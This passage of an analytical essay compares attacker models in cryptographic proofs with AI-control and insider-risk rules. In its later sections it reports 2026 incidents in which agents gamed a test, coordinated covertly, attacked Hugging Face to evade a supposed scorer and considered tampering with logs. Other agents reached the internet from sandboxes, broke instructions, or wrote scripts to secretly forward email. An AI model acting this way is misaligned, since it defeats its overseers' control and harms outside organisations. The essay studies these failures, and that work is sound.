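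OpenSSH reacted differently to each kind of failure, so the attacker could tell which checks the packet had passed. Passing the first check revealed 14 bits of the message. If the packet passed both, the attacker could recover all 32 bits by sending at most 2^14 more blocks.

Each failed attempt ends the connection, so the attack is mainly useful when the same secret, such as a password, is sent over many connections. Against an unmodified server, Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits several times but never saw the 32-bit attack succeed in the time they had. They then altered the server to make success more likely and confirmed that the 32-bit attack worked.

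The CBC version with a security proof would have been no safer. If OpenSSH had adopted it in the obvious way, the attacker could have chosen the starting block and then needed at most 2^14 + 2^4 (16,400) connections to recover, with certainty, 32 bits of a secret that stayed the same across connections. The attacker could also have told two chosen messages apart every time, a distinguishing advantage of 1.

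In the model behind the proof, every ciphertext arrived whole, there was only one error message, and there was no length field. The theorem is still true of the scheme in the model. Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, write that the attacks "partially invalidate" the 2002 analysis, which seems fair because that analysis was supposed to be about SSH.

Paterson and Watson's own model lets the attacker send a ciphertext in fragments, which the receiver stores until it has enough to continue. They used it to prove the security of SSH with counter mode, another way of using a block cipher. Counter mode had resisted the 2009 attacks, but they point out in their slides that the earlier proof had not guaranteed this.

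### Thieves who left the cipher alone

The designers of early cash-machine networks encrypted customers' PINs and prepared for skilled attackers who would try to break the encryption. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson looked at how thieves had actually taken the money and found that most frauds came from mistakes in implementation and management.

People could exploit cash machines without knowing anything about ciphers. One type of machine had a test routine that paid out ten banknotes when somebody typed a 14-digit code, and a bank printed the code in its branch manual. Some machines printed the full account number on receipts, so a thief could watch a customer type a PIN, pick up the receipt and make a working card. A maintenance engineer put a small computer inside a machine to record card details and PINs.

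The designers had implicitly treated clerks, engineers and manuals as trusted components. British banks were so confident in the design that when customers disputed a withdrawal, the banks told them they must be mistaken or lying.

Giving the attacker another query wouldn't have solved this. Anderson wanted designers to copy the engineers of safety-critical systems, who list the ways a system could fail, write down what is supposed to prevent each failure, and check that people of ordinary skill can operate the system. This approach is much less precise than the revisions to the SSH model, but it covers far more of what went wrong.

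### Does "provable security" mislead?

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which appeared online in January 2006, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that mathematical theorems and proofs often have limited relevance to cryptography and frequently mislead people. One of their examples was OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption. Bellare and Rogaway published it in 1994, and people believed its proof covered chosen-ciphertext attacks until 2001, when Victor Shoup found a gap in it.

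Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, calls their claims "utterly wrong". He argues that intuition is a poor guide when there is an adversary, because the adversary acts after the designer has finished and looks for situations the designer didn't expect. He thinks mistaken proofs are a reason to check proofs more carefully, not to give them up.

He also thinks that critics blame the wrong part of the method. People used to construct schemes that satisfied inadequate definitions of security. When somebody broke these schemes, some people blamed the proofs, which were correct, instead of the definitions.

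The two sides also disagree about how much a single random bit matters in one signature scheme. The known proof gives a much stronger guarantee if the signer adds the bit to each message before signing it. Koblitz and Menezes found it hard to believe that leaving out the bit would help a forger, so they thought the simpler version was just as good. Goldreich objects that the proof they are relying on uses the bit.

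The SSH case supports Goldreich on this point. The 2002 proof depended on packets arriving whole, but an engineer could easily have taken that for a detail and assumed that the theorem also applied to packets arriving in pieces. For the CBC version, the attacker's advantage was negligible with whole packets and 1 with fragments.

The SSH case supports Koblitz and Menezes on misleading language. The 2002 paper said it was possible to "fix the security of SSH at low cost". Albrecht and colleagues quoted this and asked how anyone knows that a change fixes the security. They still saw great value in security proofs, and two of them later wrote the next proof. They objected to people treating a theorem about a model as a fact about software.

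Goldreich also dislikes the phrase "provable security", but for the odd reason that "provable" is redundant, since scientists shouldn't call a system secure unless they can establish that it is. The bigger problem is that the phrase leaves out the attacker. "Secure against an attacker who sends whole packets" would have been clumsy, but it would have shown OpenSSH's programmers what to check. Rogaway warns that users will misuse any tool that provides less than they expect, and people will misuse a theorem for the same reason.

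Goldreich recognises that people can read too much into a proof. Many proofs replace a hash function with an imaginary one whose outputs are completely random. He considers this method a good sanity check that people came to mistake for proof of actual security, and he would like to abolish it.

Goldreich's weakest claim is that the only assumptions a designer can justify are about the adversary's computing power. None of the four attackers in these cases had more computing power than the designers expected. Charlie needed Alice to contact him, Kocher's attacker needed a clock, the SSH attacker needed to send a packet in pieces, and a thief needed a branch manual. Every model also includes assumptions about what the attacker can see and touch, and in these cases those assumptions failed. Goldreich accepts that a discipline's basic models rest on intuition, so the two sides disagree less than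 they think. A proof can correct a designer's intuitions about what follows from a model, but the designer can still be wrong about what belongs in it.

### How much does a failure teach?

Defenders of explicit adversary models say that their failures are informative because people can identify the broken assumption and change it. Lowe's attack is a good example, since the model had left out dishonest participants and adding one name to one message fixed the protocol. SSH is more instructive because researchers have had to revise its model several times.

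After the 2009 attack, OpenSSH's programmers stopped attackers from learning the length by counting bytes. In 2016, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues found in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* that an attacker could still learn it by measuring how long the server took to compute the tag, a timing attack of the kind Kocher had described. They also extended the fragment model to cover forged and altered messages, and proved three newer SSH encryption schemes secure in the extended model.

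The next attack used the packet numbers. Both sides of an SSH connection count packets without sending the count, and include the number when they calculate the tag, so that the receiver can detect a missing packet. But the count starts before encryption does. *Terrapin Attack* (2023) describes how an attacker between the two computers can insert a harmless extra message before encryption starts, which puts the client's count one ahead, and then delete the first encrypted packet from the server. The two counts then match again, so the client doesn't detect the loss. *Terrapin Attack* adds that earlier proofs for some of the affected modes, apparently those from 2016, relied on an assumption about packet numbers that isn't true of SSH.

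Christiano's guess about a weakness in SSH's security proof turned out to be right.

In *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026) let the attacker set the packet numbers and tested eight encryption modes against three attackers. The weakest sees only ciphertexts, the next also learns the messages, and the strongest chooses them. Four modes fail against the weakest attacker. Counter mode, the subject of the 2010 proof, survives that attacker but fails once the attacker knows the messages. Schwenk and colleagues also found a new attack on CBC in SSH's original design, which had seemed unaffected. This attack works when the attacker can choose the messages. Only AES-GCM withstood all three attackers.

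This is strong evidence for the claim about informative failure. One attack revealed a single power missing from the model, and adding that power made it possible to judge all eight modes and uncovered an attack that nobody had published.

Yet people always discovered these omissions after an attack. Readers can check an assumption that a model states, such as the number of computers the LOCKSS attacker controls, but an unstated assumption is much harder to notice. No cryptographer had written down the assumption that attackers can't time a computation, so critics had no statement to dispute.

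Revised models also have gaps. Schwenk and colleagues prove a CBC design secure against an attacker who knows the messages, but attackers had already recovered plaintext from that same design in 2009. The two results are consistent because the proof is about tampering with the stream of packets, not reading them. Someone who saw only the word "secure" would wrongly conclude that the design also kept the messages secret.

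A new clause can even help the attacker. The usual requirements for a blockchain make every computer process transactions in the same order, but they don't prevent an attacker from getting its transaction placed ahead of someone else's. *Adversary-Augmented Simulation for Fairness Evaluation and Defense in Hyperledger Fabric* (Mahe, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) discusses a rule meant to stop this. If most computers receive one transaction before another, the system must process that one first. But an attacker with a fast connection can see a customer's transaction and get its own to most of the computers before the customer's arrives, so the rule requires the system to process the attacker's first.

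Identifying what the model left out doesn't fix the systems already in use, either. Albrecht and colleagues scanned the internet about seven years after the first SSH attack and found 130,980 OpenSSH servers that were still vulnerable to it. Another 886,449 servers running Dropbear, a smaller version of SSH, were vulnerable to a variant.

People also can't learn from a failure they never hear about. Anderson contrasted cryptography with aviation, where investigators publish the cause of a crash and other manufacturers can act on it. Banks and governments kept their failures secret, so designers continued to defend cash machines against expert codebreakers while thieves used discarded receipts to steal from accounts.

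## AI failures that the stated rules leave out

Some gaps in the rules for AI are easier to find than those in the SSH model, because the people who wrote the rules said who the attacker is and whom they trust. The table classifies six short failure stories under Villa and colleagues' security game, AI control's conservative assumptions, and the US government's definition of insider risk.

| Failure story | Villa game | AI control | Insider risk |
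|---|---|---|---|
| A well-meaning model makes a coding error that wipes a database | Excluded | Excluded | Admitted |
| A misaligned model deliberately does poor safety research | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted |
| Copies of a misaligned model cover for one another | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted |
| An employee helps a misaligned model by switching off its monitor | Excluded | Excluded | Admitted |
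| The weaker model that developers trust as a monitor is itself misaligned | Excluded | Excluded | Admitted |
| Engineers connect a test environment to the internet by mistake, and an agent in it attacks a real company | Excluded | Excluded | Doubtful |

The Villa game excludes all six because it counts only harm that malicious actors other than the model cause with the powers the game gives them. The coding error and the badly connected test involve no malicious actor. In the stories about poor research, cooperating copies and the misaligned monitor, the only hostile party is a model. The employee is malicious, but switching off a monitor isn't one of the powers the game gives an attacker. If the employee had tampered with the training data instead, the story would count.

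The two stories in which the untrusted model does the harm itself fall within the scope of AI control. Phuong and colleagues list "work sabotage" among the attacker's objectives, which means thwarting attempts to use the AI for progress on alignment, safety or security. The coding error is out of scope because the model has no hostile goal, although a monitor designed to catch sabotage might well catch it. The employee and the weaker model are out of scope because control researchers usually trust both. The last story is also out of scope, because the agent isn't trying to defeat any safeguard and control researchers normally assume engineers have set up the safeguards as described.

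The insider-risk column is again based on the assumption of authorised access and possible damage to national security, though poor research at a private company may not threaten national security. Intent doesn't matter, so the coding error counts as well as the sabotage. Cooperating copies count as several insiders, and the employee is the kind of insider the definition was meant to cover. The last story is doubtful because the agent had authorised access to the test environment but not to the company it attacked.

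The second story no longer counts under AI control's rules if the AI is sincerely trying to do good research and does it poorly. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks most of the danger comes from cases like this.

### Poor research without a schemer

Wentworth argued in 2025 that control research covers only deliberate scheming by early transformative AI, the first systems able to speed up research dramatically. He considers such scheming a small part of the risk.

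Wentworth's simplified model has two stages, early AI of roughly human ability and then superintelligence, which he expects to kill people or permanently disempower them unless somebody has solved hard technical problems beforehand. Control researchers hope that early AI will help solve those problems. In the failure story Wentworth finds most typical, a company asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence and gets what he calls slop, an answer that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The alignment team can't test the answer on a superintelligence without risking everyone's life, and the company goes ahead, believing the problem is solved.

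He illustrates slop with AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks, which show small birds with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but a person who has never seen one can't easily tell. Someone eventually has to check the pictures against a real chick, and the alignment team won't have a superintelligence to check its work against.

Nobody in this story is lying. In one variant, the AI flatters the team with clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work. In another, a researcher asks the AI to attack its own proposal and gets back arguments that sound good but have lethal loopholes. In a third, a researcher examines the AI and concludes that it isn't scheming, but this doesn't show that its answers are right. A safety case based on the control assumptions could be correct in every detail, and the company would still be relying on a bad solution.

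One commenter expected people to notice the problem, since the same AIs would be solving old puzzles in physics and biology. Wentworth replied that such breakthroughs are easy to verify, but alignment isn't. When people rate work they can't check, an answer that appeals to their predictable biases can outscore a good one, and training then selects for such answers. The plan in Christiano's camera story gets chosen the same way, except that it relies on a fake video instead of a persuasive argument. Wentworth notes that AI already does best in mathematics and programming, where checking is easiest. But he also expects a major change in how AI is built before it becomes really powerful, which makes today's pattern weaker evidence about later systems.

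Another commenter doubted that an AI would produce poor research unknowingly. He argued that an AI at least as good at alignment research as he is should know when it is producing slop, just as he would if he were paid by the word and nobody read the result. If he is right, AI control's rules do cover some of Wentworth's cases, because a model that knowingly presents bad work as good is deceiving its developers.

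Wentworth's other complaint is about more powerful successors. Control researchers mostly agree that their methods won't contain a superintelligence. He thinks adding intermediate generations of AI doesn't help, because each has to align the next. He hears many researchers put the chance of doom at 2 to 20 percent, apparently because they think early AI has that chance of scheming successfully. He finds the range sensible for successful scheming by early AI, but expects most of the danger to come from other sources.

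### The crux, and some arithmetic

Shlegeris called this a reasonable account of AI control's main limitations, but found it a very unconvincing reason to give control less than, say, 20 percent of all safety research effort. Stopping early scheming AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research seemed robustly good to him, though he admitted he hadn't justified an estimate of its importance in detail anywhere.

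He also confirmed where the line runs. Getting useful research out of an AI that is scheming is a control problem, even if his team had mostly studied sudden catastrophes because they are simpler. Getting useful research out of an AI that isn't scheming is not a control problem. (Another commenter pointed out that some researchers have proposed extending control tests to threats without a schemer.)

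Shlegeris and Wentworth therefore agree on what the rule excludes but disagree about how much that matters. Shlegeris thought that slop would be much harder to deal with if the AIs were scheming too. Wentworth thought they probably wouldn't scheme enough, or competently enough, for scheming to be the main obstacle. About eight months later, Wentworth described the crux of their disagreement, which they hadn't debated. He expects scheming by early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

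A commenter put numbers into Wentworth's two-stage model. The chance of surviving both stages is

(1 − early risk) × (1 − later risk)

and the commenter assumed that an extra billion dollars would roughly double the odds of getting through whichever stage it was spent on.

| Where the money goes | Early risk | Later risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10% | 99% | 0.9% |
| AI control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
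| Alignment of later AI | 10% | 98% | 1.8% |

Halving the early risk adds 0.05 percentage points, while cutting the later risk by one point adds 0.9, or 18 times as much. The commenter still concluded that both were well worth billions of dollars, and that the model was therefore not an argument against control research. That is fair if there is money for both, but a funder who had to choose would side with Wentworth.

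But the calculation treats the two stages as independent. Shlegeris would dispute this, because an early AI that schemes can ruin the research meant for the later stage. If there is an even chance that this happens and the billion dollars spent on alignment achieves nothing, the expected chance of survival after that spending drops from 1.8 to 1.35 percent. Control measures that reliably prevented the sabotage would be worth 0.45 points, nine times their value in the table. If scheming is as unlikely as Wentworth believes, nearly all of that extra value disappears.

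### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest AI incident of 2026 doesn't fit either man's main worry very well. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces it to an OpenAI test in July called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken in the specified way, so many agents had an impossible task.

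Many of those agents found each other while looking for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents seem to have attacked a company mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed a program would read the records of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked the company to get round this check, but as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had none, and the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

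Of the assumptions Shlegeris lists, the one about coordination held up best. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents on the board during the attack joined in. But their cooperation was far from perfect. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Agents began signing their messages after one accidentally impersonated another.

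The agents also needed a message board, so the incident doesn't show that copies can coordinate without communicating. It may still suggest this, because the agent that founded the main board didn't know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier.

About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. In the Villa game, an agent that puts a message into another agent's context is using the `inject_infer` power. Oddly, the game might therefore admit the messages that the research model sent to Sol, with the research model as the attacker, but exclude the far more numerous messages that it sent to copies of itself.

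### No single hostile goal

The assumption that every copy is consistently trying to defeat the safety measures for one hostile purpose was much less accurate. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 had a broader interest in credentials and shared infrastructure, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An AI model sorted the agents by motive, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully, but the motives are clearly mixed.

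The agents knew that the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least a fifth were interested in tampering with the records of their actions, and in the cases the investigators saw, they aimed to fool the scorer rather than people. The version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong mentions an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on METR's data, reports that three agents considered warning humans, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

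Many safeguards work the same way whatever the model's motive. A boundary that could hold a hostile model would also have held these agents, which is a good reason to assume a hostile model. But designers also use the attacker's goals to decide what to protect. A designer who expects a model to try to escape or sabotage safety research might not think to protect clues about a test's scorer, or the company that might be storing them.

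The mixed motives also undermine AI control's assumption that the model knows exactly which safety measures it faces. That assumption is conservative if the model is determined to do harm, since knowledge can only help it. But the agents in July would probably have done less harm if they had known more, because an agent that knew nobody was checking its records would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face.

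### A participant helps with the investigation

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and only six days on OpenAI's premises. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They said doing the work by hand would have been completely infeasible, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

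Sol made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators didn't notice Sol lying, but wrote, "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Greenblatt had no strong reason to think that Sol would sabotage the inquiry, but he expects that to change with future models.

This is close to the fifth story in the table, since the investigators had to rely on a model they couldn't vouch for.

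In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, who also wrote the story about Alex, calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it may be the last one people get. The agents resembled Alex in putting a good score above what their developers wanted. But they made little attempt to win anyone's trust first, and a good score is a much narrower goal than the power Alex seeks.

### Boundaries that weren't sound

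In its rules for the test, OpenAI also assumed that its agents couldn't reach each other or the outside world. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had been leaving notes for one another during training since May, and that some had found a way onto the internet by the end of that month. OpenAI replaced the compromised service in early July and restarted its tests, but the agents were leaving messages again within two days.

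Anadolu Agency reported in July that three models at Anthropic had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April 2026. This roughly matches the sixth story in the table, which is excluded under both the Villa game and AI control. As with the early cash machines, the weak point was something the designers had taken for granted.

A rule about the boundary itself would cover both incidents. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proposes a formal model for AI agents that test other people's security. An operator lists the systems the agent may touch, and attacking any other system is a violation. The model treats the agent as untrusted, but its main attacker is an outsider who controls the system under test and tries to hijack the agent. No such outsider was involved at OpenAI, but the scope rule works without one. A referee with the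 list and a reliable record of the agent's actions can decide whether the agent broke the rule, even without knowing why it did so.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, among others, draws similar advice from ordinary computer security. Citing 11 real attacks on agents, it recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and having the surrounding system enforce the rules, instead of relying on the model to resist attack. Somebody also has to check the surrounding system, because it can itself be badly set up, as it was in July.

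Neither proposal helps with Wentworth's slop. An agent can write a convincing but mistaken paper on alignment without touching a single forbidden machine.

### Findings since October

Later incidents have been harder to classify. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip, submitted a federal form against instructions, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. The news report *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) doesn't name an outside attacker in any of these cases. The insider-risk definition fits the tip poorly because the public can send tips to the police without special access.

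Later that month, about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A company called Trajectory Labs had asked them for the official answers to nonexistent FrontierMath problems and repeatedly told them never to give up, but nobody told them to break into anything. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on BleepingComputer's reporting, says the agents sent 36,411 requests to a test service in three hours and made more than 200 attempts to reach confidential evaluation logs. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

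In the Villa game, the attacker always chooses the prompt. The incident is a safety problem because researchers typed Trajectory Labs' instructions to see what would happen. If a criminal had typed them hoping to get Epoch's data, it would have been an attack, even though the agents would have done the same things to the same website.

In a stranger case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts after its context was reset to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects, but isn't certain, that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections. If so, a defence against outside attackers helped produce what looks like an insider attack. A rule that counts only completed harm would exclude this case.

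The same article gives a United Nations scientific panel's definition of loss of control, which is that humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The definition doesn't mention motive, so it easily covers the Hugging Face attack. It is less clear whether it covers an agent that wrote a harmful script and left it alone.

Honest error may be the biggest omission by number of cases. Researchers at Texas A&M University rebuilt 108 reported agent accidents offline, and 62 of them involved no attacker, according to Head Topics' *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト 主要5モデルのミス再発率は最大3割*. In those 62, the agents were doing what somebody had asked but missed ordinary traps, such as a test that shared a live database or a payment in the wrong unit. The researchers reproduced the damage in 96 of the 108 cases, sometimes only after switching to an older model or adjusting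 the set-up. Repeating a rule such as "don't change this" in the user's instructions did not prevent most of the damage.

Their method shows that a test can have clear rules without an attacker. For each accident, they built a second version with only the suspected cause removed. A program determined the result by inspecting the final state of the files and data, so the result didn't depend on the agent's own report. The sample consists of accidents that people noticed and reported, so it can't include research with errors nobody has discovered.

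Rules that depend on motive also need facts that companies often don't disclose. The company Manifold Security compiled 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24 percent of them and the exact model and version in 12 percent, as IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports. Without knowing the cause, a reader often can't tell an honest error from sabotage.

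METR wants outside researchers to investigate such cases in depth. The questions listed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* include whether the agents deceived anyone, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and which training runs taught them to behave that way. The Hugging Face investigators could look into the first question, but their agreement with OpenAI put the other two out of scope.
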